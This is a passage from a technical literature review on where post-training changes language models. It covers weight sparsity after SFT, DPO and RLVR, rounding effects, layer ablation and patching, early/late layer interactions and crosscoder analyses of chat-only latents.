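### The output matrix

After the last layer, the output matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared this matrix in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength. Each direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens and calculated how similar their rows in the matrix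 were.

In Gemma, the lists were the same before and after post-training, and the similarity scores differed by less than 0.003. In Qwen, several directions that had favoured brackets and punctuation in the base model favoured Turkish, Korean and English words in the chat model. The similarity score of one such direction fell from 0.33 to 0.23.

Miyashita concludes that post-training left Gemma's output matrix alone and restructured Qwen's. The Gemma result is weaker than that, because many small weight changes could leave the strongest directions in place. The Qwen result may partly be an artefact of the method, for two reasons:

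- A decomposition determines each direction only up to its sign. The published code takes the highest-scoring tokens without fixing the sign, so a flip between the two models would list tokens from the opposite end of an unchanged direction.
- When two directions have nearly equal strength, a small change to the matrix can mix them. In the Qwen chat model, the strengths of the second to twentieth directions run from 22.9 down to 14.3, an average gap of about 0.5. In Gemma they run from 107 to 32, an average gap of about 4. A change of the same size would disturb Qwen's directions much more.

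Subtracting one matrix from the other, as in the comparisons of layer weights, would show how much each had changed.

### How much each stage changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. It counts a weight as unchanged if its 16-bit values before and after the stage differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. SFT left 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in the models examined, including the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3. DPO, the next stage of Tülu 3, left 81.4% unchanged in the 8B model and 95.2% in the 70B model.

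The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning, but many of its checkpoints come from preference tuning with DPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO. Tuning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged across the main set of preference-tuned and reinforcement-learning checkpoints. Including an ORPO model from an appendix lowers the bottom of that range to 53.2%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test on models trained with RLVR. A weight $w$ counts as unchanged if its new value $\hat w$ satisfies

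$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3} \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

Any two different numbers in the 16-bit format differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so this test counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical before and after training. By this measure, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged and RLVR left 36% to 92%.

The table compares the stages in four model series. The Tülu 3 figures use a cut-off of $10^{-8}$, the smallest that Mukherjee and colleagues tried and the closest to the test used for the other models.

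| Model | Training step | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | base to SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | SFT to RLVR | 69.5% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B | base to SFT | 18.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B | base to RLVR | 68.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT to DPO | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT to DPO | 87.6% |

When a recipe starts with SFT, most of the weights that differ between the base and chat models change before preference tuning begins. This helps explain why comparisons of base and chat models find changes in nearly every tensor.

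Longer reinforcement learning seems to change more weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint. In the three trained on maths or code alone, 45.5% to 53.8% of weights were unchanged. The figures were 36.3% and 38.4% for the other two, which came from a project that ran for more than 3,000 steps on mixed data. The data also differed, so training length may not be the only cause.

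None of these figures measures RLHF. Zhu and colleagues label two models RLHF, but one was trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Mukherjee and colleagues include PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, but only in models trained on maths. RLHF may change a similar share of weights to RLVR, because in both the model learns from its own replies, but neither study tests this.

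### How rounding hides small changes

Most released models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, so a larger weight needs a larger update to change its stored value. In the example below, training adds 0.000005 to each of four weights.

| Weight before | Gap between stored values | Change after rounding | Identical stored value? | Within $10^{-5}$? |
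|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.005 | 0.0000305 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000038 | no | yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000048 | no | yes |

In 32-bit storage, all four weights would differ from their old values. In bfloat16, two count as changed under an exact comparison, and none do under the $10^{-5}$ cut-off. The same update can therefore look dense, half sparse or completely sparse. If the update were four times as large, three of the four weights would count as changed under both bfloat16 tests.

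The cut-off matters just as much for some real models. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered theirs from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in a PPO maths model and from 96.0% to 71.8% in a KTO model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in DeepSeek's 7B maths model. The share fell by 24 to 30 percentage points in four of the twelve checkpoints and by less than 8 in the rest. Rankings of training methods at the larger cut-off are therefore unreliable.

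Rounding also explains why the learning rate matters so much. A full AdamW step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-6}$, at which a weight of 0.02 needs about 60 full steps in one direction before its stored value changes. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a rate from one of the SFT runs discussed below, the same weight needs two steps. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite another study in which most of the sparsity disappeared when weights were stored in 32 bits.

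Zhu and colleagues argue, however, that limited precision can't produce the pattern alone, because the training software they used keeps its optimiser states and accumulates gradients in 32 bits. They conclude that reinforcement learning consistently changes some weights more than others, and that rounding then hides the smaller changes.

### Two counts for the same Qwen3-14B model

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, report a very different result. They compared Qwen3-14B with two SFT versions and one RLVR version and found that about 98% of parameters had changed in all three. They conclude that the training objective, rather than the share of weights changed, explains why SFT and reinforcement learning lead to different behaviour.

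The RLVR model appears to be the same released checkpoint as the 14B model in the table of stages, where only 31.7% of weights had changed. Zhu and colleagues' test already counts every change that 16-bit storage can record, so a lower cut-off can't explain the gap. If both teams compared the same 16-bit files, they should have found nearly the same number.

Two details suggest that Bai and colleagues used a different starting model for their comparison:

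- The total size of the change is almost the same in the three versions (29,462 and 29,034 for SFT, 29,134 for RLVR), although the SFT learning rate was 50 times higher.
- Exactly 55.23% of the normalisation weights changed in each version. Three separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, especially as Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly changes these weights.

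A large difference shared by all three versions would produce both patterns. One possible cause is that the comparison used the official Qwen3-14B chat model instead of the base model. This is only a hypothesis, and the paper describes the reference as the base model. Repeating the comparison with the exact files would settle the question. Until then, the 98% figure is poor evidence that RLVR changes as many weights as SFT.

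### Why the later stages change fewer weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty explains why so many weights stay unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the penalty. It made almost no difference, as 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning limits each step even without an explicit penalty, partly because common algorithms clip large changes in token probabilities. They derive a bound on the weight change $\Delta$ from a single step. If the step changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then approximately

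$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature along the directions the update can take, or how strongly the outputs respond to a small change in the weights. With $K = 0.001$ and $\mu = 0.1$, for example, the norm of the step can't exceed about 0.14. The bound is loose if some directions barely affect the output, since $\mu$ is then close to zero. It also applies to one step at a time, and thousands of small steps can add up to a large change.

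Mukherjee and colleagues favour another explanation, based on the training data. If the model already gives its training replies a high probability, learning from them should require little change. Their evidence is that the share of unchanged weights follows the data more closely than the training method:

| Training | Replies close to what the model would write? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
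| SFT on the model's own selected replies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 91.2% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | no | 6.8% |
| DPO, Zephyr-7B-beta | no | 7.7% |

These results count against the idea that SFT always changes most weights and preference tuning always changes few. They don't prove that the data alone explains the differences, because the table combines different models and training runs. Learning rate could also explain them, since much of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised it. A decisive test would vary the data while keeping the model, learning rate and number of steps fixed.

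### Where the changed weights lie

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that, for both DPO and PRIME, a reinforcement learning method they applied to maths, the share of unchanged weights was similar across layers and across the attention and feed-forward matrices. This seems to differ from the rise towards the output described for SFT, but the two results use different measures. The share depends only on how many weights changed, so two layers can have the same share even if the changes in one are ten times larger.

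The normalisation layers were the exception and hardly changed. Rounding may explain this as well, because their weights are often close to 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.004 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that takes roughly 4,000 full steps in the same direction.

Some results show differences between matrices. In *PRISM* (2026), the attention value and output projections had the largest shares of changed parameters, at 5.7% and 5.6% in Granite-3.3 and 8.5% and 7.2% in Nemotron-H.

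For a rough comparison with another model, Zhu and colleagues report how much the sets of changed weights would overlap by chance in the 13th layer of their five related RLVR models. If each run changed the same share $p$ of a matrix, the expected overlap (shared weights divided by all weights changed in either run) is $p/(2-p)$. Solving for $p$ suggests that each run changed about 64% of the weights in the value projection, 54% in the output projection and 61% to 62% in the feed-forward matrices. The value projection again has the highest share, but the output projection has the lowest. These results don't establish that either attention or feed-forward matrices generally change more.

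Different training runs tend to change the same weights within a matrix. In the five RLVR models, the overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance, even though the training data and algorithms differed. The changed weights formed stripes along rows or columns. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed in DPO, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

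The starting model appears to determine much of this pattern. Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of the attention matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs, then repeated the training. The overlap between the weights that changed in this run and in the original run fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others. Rounding may also contribute, since a rotation changes the size of individual weights and therefore how large an update must be to change each stored value.

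The same problem affects the paper's central claim, that RLVR avoids a model's "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. RLVR changed these weights less often than chance would predict and changed small weights more often. But principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need bigger updates before a change shows up after rounding, so rounding alone would push the counts in this direction.

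Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLVR several times, each time allowing only some of its weights to change. When only the principal half could change, the model's outputs diverged from the starting model's more slowly than in any other run. When only the small and non-principal weights could change, about 70% of the total, training closely followed an ordinary run and reached similar accuracy. This is better evidence that RLVR makes little use of the principal weights, at least in this model.

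Mukherjee and colleagues trained models normally with DPO and PRIME, then restarted from the original weights and updated only those that had changed the first time. The restricted models did slightly better on average, scoring 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. At the $10^{-5}$ cut-off, they matched the normally trained models in 94.0% and 90.5% of weights, respectively. At a cut-off of $10^{-4}$ the match was 100%, but this is a weak test because, at the peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a weight would need about 200 full steps in one direction to move that far.

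## Are the layers that change most the ones that matter most?

The layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most. SFT usually changes weights and activations most near the output, but in several experiments, changes in the middle of the network, or even in the first layer, affected behaviour more. Late layers still matter, since swapping them often changes the next token. But in the chat models tested so far, about two-thirds of their effect depends on the input they receive from the tuned earlier layers.

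Researchers have long treated the size of a change as a guide to its importance. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019) cited evidence that fine-tuning changes the last few layers most and inferred that only those layers need tuning. The results partly supported this, since tuning the last quarter of the layers performed within 10% of tuning them all on most tasks. However, the tasks were narrow, such as sentiment classification, and much less demanding than conversation.

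### Weight change and benchmark gains

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025) compared the size of each layer's change with the benefit of tuning. The study started 1,070 SFT runs on twelve base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 1,059 finished. The ten English training datasets covered general instructions, code, maths and older language-processing tasks. Some runs used full fine-tuning and others LoRA, with 1,000 or 20,000 examples per dataset. The main results cover ten of the twelve models.

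At each depth, the researchers calculated how much the weights had changed and how strongly that change correlated with the tuned models' overall benchmark gains. The weights change more towards the output, but the correlation peaks about 60% of the way through the network. At that depth, the correlation also holds among models tuned from the same base model, so it doesn't arise merely because some base models both change more and improve more.

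A correlation of this kind shows which layers' changes vary with the gains, but not which changes the gains require. Suppose four tuned models gain 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Their middle layers change by 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and their late layers by 5.0, 5.2, 5.2 and 5.0. The correlation with the gains is 1 for the middle layers and 0 for the late ones, yet undoing the late change might eliminate the gain in all four models. A layer that changes by a similar amount in every run will show little correlation, even if every run depends on it.

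The training data could also cause both the change in the middle layers and the improvement in performance. Harada and colleagues found that datasets bring larger gains when the base model already predicts their text well. If such datasets also change the middle layers more, the two would be correlated even if changing the middle layers doesn't cause the improvement.

Their activation measurements point to the same depth. At the last prompt token, they estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how prompts differ. SFT barely changed this dimension in the lower half of the network. From a depth of about 0.6 to the output, it was higher than in the base model for all but one of the ten models. Harada and colleagues conclude that mid-layer updates expand the space the model uses. That is plausible, but as with other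 activation measures, the change may begin in lower layers and become visible only at about 0.6.

### Layers a model can't do without

A layer can also matter because the model fails without it. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer at a time to zero, so that the layer added nothing to the residual stream. They did this for every layer in four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, the chat model, a version distilled from DeepSeek R1 and a version trained with RLVR.

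On maths problems, removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. The same layers were critical in all four versions. On trivia questions, no single layer was critical, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%.

Pretraining therefore seems to determine which layers maths depends on, and post-training leaves that dependence in place. This doesn't show where a chat model's improvement comes from, because removing layer 23 destroys a skill the base model already had, and would do so even if post-training had never changed that layer. Finding the changes that matter requires training, restoring or swapping only part of what post-training changed.

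### Preference tuning in selected layers

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, used DPO to train only one block of neighbouring layers in each run. They added LoRA matrices to the attention projections of nine of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried eight overlapping blocks per model, each with three random seeds, and trained on 10,000 pairs of better and worse replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

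Their main measure was the DPO loss on preference pairs held out from training. With an untrained adapter, the loss is 0.6931 (the natural logarithm of 2), because the model is still identical to its reference. The table shows how far each placement lowered the loss from that value.

| Placement of the LoRA matrices | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First window | 0.0012 | 0.0232 |
| Best window | 0.0178 | 0.0373 |
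| Last window | 0.0078 | 0.0115 |
| All layers, as many parameters as one window | 0.0076 | 0.0248 |
| All layers, about three times as many parameters | 0.0190 | 0.0386 |

In both models, LoRA in one well-placed window of layers did nearly as well as LoRA in all layers, which used three times the parameters. To isolate the effect of placement, Chen and colleagues compared an adapter in the middle third of each network with one of the same size spread over all layers. The middle-third adapter had the lower loss, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama.

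However, the "middle" layers sit at quite different depths in the two models. The best window runs from layer 13 to 21 in Qwen (relative depths of about 0.46 to 0.79) and from layer 6 to 16 in Llama (about 0.19 to 0.53), so the two barely overlap in depth. All the effects are also small in absolute terms. Even with the best windows, the models ranked only about 60% of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

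A lower loss didn't reliably produce better replies either. Two language models judged replies to 1,000 prompts. For Llama, both preferred the adapter spread over all layers to the equally large one in the middle third, by 7.6 and 8.3 percentage points, even though the all-layer adapter had a higher loss. For Qwen, one judge preferred the middle window by 8.1 points and the other found no clear difference. A blind human comparison of the selected window with the larger all-layer adapter, on 120 prompts per model, was inconclusive for both models. The three researchers did the judging, using Chinese translations.

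Chen and colleagues also trained adapters in all layers and then switched some of them off. In Qwen, keeping only the middle third preserved 76.5% of the loss reduction, compared with 15.7% for the first third and 29.1% for the last. In Llama, the middle third preserved 64.5%, the first 49.7% and the last 12.7%. These shares add up to more than 100% in both models, so the effects of the three blocks partly overlap. The pattern for judged quality was again different. Switching off Llama's first third lowered it by 0.45 points on a five-point scale, while switching off the middle third made no clear difference.

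Training the early layers worked even better in another DPO experiment. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) applied DPO to SFT versions of two Llama models, training only the first few or last few layers. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares replies.

| Layers that DPO could change | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
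|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 2.83% | 3.06% |
| Last layer | 3.52% | 4.03% |
| Last three layers | 1.85% | 4.05% |
| First layer | 9.49% | 14.94% |
| First three layers | 9.24% | 16.38% |
| All layers | 11.44% | 20.16% |

In the 8B model, training only the first layer produced about 70% of the gain from training all layers, while training only the last layer produced about 6%. One likely reason is that the frozen later layers can amplify a change in the first layer, as in Wu's experiment, while only the output matrix follows the last layer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast for Llama-3.1-8B, but it describes the experiment in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent evidence.

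Neither table supports a general rule that preference tuning happens in the middle layers. Zhu, Zhang and Wang didn't test middle layers on their own, so their results can't be used to compare those layers with the first. Both teams found early layers more useful than late ones in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the first window of layers was the worst place to train. Training only the last layers worked poorly in both Llama experiments, and also when Zhao, Gong and colleagues tuned separate segments of OLMo 2.

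Training the late layers can still be necessary. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) froze one block of layers at a time during reinforcement learning of models that read both images and text. The gains disappeared when the late layers were frozen. This kind of test shows whether a block has to change for the model to improve. Testing whether changing that block is enough requires training it alone, and a block can pass either test and fail the other.

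Large gradients don't reliably show which layers are useful either. Sawant (2026), in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO. Accuracy was 70.0% when layers with larger gradients got larger LoRA matrices, and 74.5% when all layers got matrices of the same size. That gap could be due to chance, because the experiment used only 200 test problems and one seed. A control that assigned the sizes at random gave a more robust result. Layers with larger matrices received larger gradients, with a correlation of 0.97 between matrix size and share of the gradient. A layer's large gradient can therefore reflect the size of its matrix rather than its importance.

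### Patching a chat model into Llama-3.2-1B

Training part of a network shows where preference tuning can take effect. It doesn't show where an existing chat model was changed. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, addressed this by patching activations between Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version, which have 16 layers. The test used 80 prompts from Anthropic's preference data, each with a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. The score was the difference in log-probability between the two:

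$$m = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states with the chat model's, one layer at a time, and recorded how much $m$ rose. The effect was largest in the middle of the network, around layer 8, and small in the early and late layers. Patching in the opposite direction made little difference, and random activations had almost no effect.

The small effect in late layers is hard to explain, because patching every position near the top of the network should transfer nearly the whole difference between the models. Either the patches covered less than the full residual stream, or the mid-layer patches overshot, as some of Laubrock's hybrids did, and made the patched model favour the chosen replies more strongly than the chat model does. In that case, the peak at layer 8 would partly reflect a mismatch between the two halves of the patched model.

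A further analysis by Chaudhury adds less support than it seems to. It used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak predictors to zero, to predict the patching effect from how far apart the models' activations were at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference there predicted a smaller effect. LASSO also tends to keep just one of several closely related predictors, such as activation differences at neighbouring layers.

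In the other analysis, patching only the four strongest directions of the activations at layer 9 had about the same effect as patching all of them (161.6 against 160.3). Chaudhury takes this as a sign that the change is low-dimensional. But the paper gives two figures for the share of variance in these directions, about 15% and 98.6%. If the higher figure is correct, the patch kept almost all of the variance, so its success is weak evidence about how many dimensions the change involves.

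Like any comparison of a base model with a finished chat model, the experiment can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. The paper describes the chat model as supervised fine-tuned in one place and labels it DPO in another. The experiment used only one pair of small models and 80 prompts, so it is at best suggestive evidence for the middle layers.

### Do the late changes work without the early ones?

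Suppose a researcher moves a chat model's late layers into the base model and the output changes. The late layers may contain a complete new skill, or they may need inputs that only the chat model's early layers supply. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, designed a test to distinguish the two cases:

1. Give both models the same raw prompt, without a chat template, and let each pick its most likely next token. While they agree, add the token to the text and continue. Stop at the first disagreement, and call the chat model's choice $c$ and the base model's choice $b$.
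2. Divide the network at a depth of about 0.6, for example at layer 19 of 32.
3. Run all four combinations of early and late layers from the two models. In each, record the margin $Y$, which is the score (logit) of $c$ minus the score of $b$. Use the chat model's final normalisation and output matrix every time, so that these don't affect the comparison.
4. Calculate what the chat model's late layers add, first after the base model's early layers and then after the chat model's own:

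$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(\text{base early, chat late}) - Y(\text{base early, base late})$$
$$\Delta_{\text{chat}} = Y(\text{chat early, chat late}) - Y(\text{chat early, base late})$$

5. Subtract one from the other to get the interaction, $I = \Delta_{\text{chat}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$.

An interaction near zero means the late change works equally well on either model's early states. A positive interaction means it works better on the chat model's early states.

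Zhou ran the test on five base and chat pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. The table compares the average over the five pairs with the result for OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on maths and tested on maths prompts.

| Models | Late layers add, after base early layers | Late layers add, after tuned early layers | Interaction |
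|---|---|---|---|
| Five base and chat pairs | 0.759 | 2.439 | 1.680 |
| OpenMath2 | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |

When the chat model's late layers follow its own early layers, they raise the logit margin of $c$ over $b$ by 2.439, which multiplies the odds by about 11.5. When they follow the base model's early layers, they raise it by 0.759, less than a third as much, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. OpenMath2's late layers have a larger effect, and all of it remains when they follow the base model's early layers, even though those early layers never went through the maths training.

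It would be wrong to assign the 1.680 logits to the early layers instead. Writing out the subtraction gives

$$I = Y(\text{chat, chat}) - Y(\text{chat, base}) - Y(\text{base, chat}) + Y(\text{base, base})$$

with the early layers named first. The formula treats the two halves alike, so it gives the same result if one starts by swapping the early layers. The interaction measures what the two changes achieve only in combination.

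The test also counted how often replacing the base model's late layers with the chat model's changed the top-ranked token. The replacement changed it in 48.6% of cases with base early layers and 52.9% with chat early layers. But it moved the chat model's token to the top in only 22.3% of cases with base early layers, compared with 51.3% with chat early layers. So with base early layers, the chat model's late layers often change the top token to one the chat model would not have produced.

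When both halves come from the chat model, the top token is $c$ by construction. In the 47% of disagreements where the swap made no difference on chat input, the base model's late layers must also have produced $c$, so the changes below depth 0.6 were enough to produce the chat model's choice.

The interaction was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 in Mistral-7B. It also stayed positive wherever Zhou divided the early layers from the late ones. It was 1.67 with the division at depth 0.4, peaked at 1.80 at depth 0.5, and fell to 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's left the average almost unchanged (1.609 before, 1.615 after), so a mismatch in how the two models orient their activations doesn't explain the interaction.

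The result depends on the choice of token, since the interaction at randomly chosen later disagreements was 56% as large as at the first one. The result applies to the next token at points where the models differ. Zhou doesn't claim that the hybrids would behave the same way when writing whole replies.

### Seven models from the same base

Differences between model families can't explain the contrast with OpenMath2, because Zhou also compared it with six other models built on Llama-3.1-8B. All seven received the same 1,400 prompts.

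| Model built on Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta's chat model | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tülu 3, final | 2.20 |

Further training doesn't automatically create an interaction. Zhou continued pretraining the same base model on either code or biomedical text. Both versions became better at predicting text from their field, but their interactions on the common prompts were only −0.002 and 0.018. The biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.28 on biomedical prompts, so the interaction depends on the prompts here too.

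In Tülu 3, the largest increase comes between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, even though DPO left most of the model's stored weights unchanged. This isn't enough to show that preference tuning ties the early and late layers together, and Zhou doesn't credit the increase to any one stage. The checkpoints are cumulative, so DPO acted on a model that SFT had already changed. Each checkpoint's prediction also first differs from the base model's at a different point in the text and over a different pair of tokens, so the three values measure different token choices.

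### Familiar instructions and invented codes

The released models differ in data, training method and amount of training. To vary one factor alone, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in plain text, in JSON, in XML or with the answer spelled backwards. One group of models learned to respond to ordinary instructions that named the format, and the other learned invented codes, such as "DAX", that had no meaning to the base model. The problems, replies, LoRA settings and number of training steps were the same for both groups.

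Both groups gave the requested format in at least 99.8% of test cases, and the overall size of the weight updates was nearly the same. The interaction at the first token of the reply was not:

| Base model | Seed | Ordinary instructions | Invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
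| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

Invented codes raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by 5.56 logits on average in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou's tentative explanation is that the base model's early layers already recognise a request for JSON, so a change in the late layers can build on that. On this account, the early layers don't recognise an invented code like "DAX" and have to learn what it means before the late layers can act on it.

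Five of the six values for Llama are negative, which means that the late change added more after the base model's early layers than after the tuned ones. Perhaps the tuned early layers had already determined the right format, leaving less for the late layers to do. Invented codes made the late layers more dependent on the tuned early ones than ordinary instructions did, but they didn't always produce a positive interaction.

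Zhou also changed the analysis. The first version compared each target token with a different alternative in the two groups, and only 2 of 468 pairs matched. The published version uses a shared alternative. A check that uses only the target token's score still finds higher interactions for invented codes, by 2.15 logits in Qwen and 4.13 in Llama. The experiment covers only two base models and one simple task, but it shows that models can learn the same replies through updates of the same size and still divide the computation differently between layers.

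A large difference in the late layers may show where a change affects the output, while part of the computation behind it happens in earlier layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, provides a possible example. It patched internal states and measured how often this corrected the answers to questions about who does what in a sentence. In Qwen3-0.6B Base, patches worked best at layers 18 to 20, where a simple classifier could also best read this information from the activations. In the chat version, they worked best at layer 26, ten layers after the classifier's best layer. The chat model seems to hold the information well before the layer where it determines the answer.

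Zhou recommends that studies attributing a change to late layers report the effect of those layers on base input as well as within the chat model, which takes one more forward pass. In OpenMath2, this would show that the late layers produce most of their effect even on base input. In a typical chat model, it would show that the researcher needs to examine the earlier layers to find out what the late ones are responding to.

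## How much of the change sits at chat-template tokens?

A large part of the change occurs at template tokens, but far from all of it. In Gemma 2 2B, restoring the chat model's mid-network states at only the template tokens removes roughly half of the measured difference early in the reply, and at most about a third over the whole reply. In tests on plain-text prompts, the change is similarly concentrated at the positions between a text and the answer, so the location of template tokens seems to matter as well as their role as markers.

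### Latents that only the chat model uses

The Gemma result comes from work with a crosscoder, which Minder and colleagues trained on the residual streams of the base and chat models at layer 13 of 26. A crosscoder describes every activation as a sum of a few learned features, called latents. Its encoder takes in both models' activations on the same text $x$ and gives each latent $j$ one strength, $f_j(x)$, which is usually zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the two activations from these strengths, with a separate direction for each model:

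$$\tilde h_b(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\,b} + b_b, \qquad \tilde h_c(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\,c} + b_c$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction $d_j^{\,b}$ has no use, and its length should shrink towards zero in training. The relative norm difference measures how far this has gone:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\,c}\| - \|d_j^{\,b}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\,c}\|, \|d_j^{\,b}\|)}\right)$$

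A latent scores 0.975 if its chat direction has length 2 and its base direction has length 0.1, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues call latents that score above 0.9 chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 and used an L1 penalty to keep the number of active latents low. Each latent's penalty is its strength times the summed length of its base and chat directions. This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways. If the concept is weaker in the base model, deleting its base direction may lower the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. The crosscoder can also split a concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent without raising the penalty. For example, one shared latent with strength 3 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6,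 and two separate latents with the same strength and length have the same total penalty (3 + 3).

The BatchTopK version has no penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. A latent can then keep its base direction wherever that direction is useful, and splitting a concept into two latents uses up two of the limited places.

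Minder and colleagues identified the false positives by measuring how strongly each latent's chat direction was present in the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. In the table, a chat-only latent is a false positive if this ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
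| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK may err in the other direction, because it favours a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. When the team removed this bias, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but most of the additional ones were artefacts. In a two-week project on the same layer of Gemma, Jacob and Santiago trained a dictionary directly on the difference between the two models' activations, so they did not have to sort latents into shared and exclusive ones.

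Of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents, 40% fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Many of them still depend on the user's message. For example, one responds to questions about the model's feelings and experiences, and another to false statements by the user.

The count may also depend on the text used to train the crosscoder. In an independent L1 crosscoder trained on the same layer without the chat template, 1.6% of latents were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder in the table. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may explain the lower share.

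### Restoring the chat model at template tokens only

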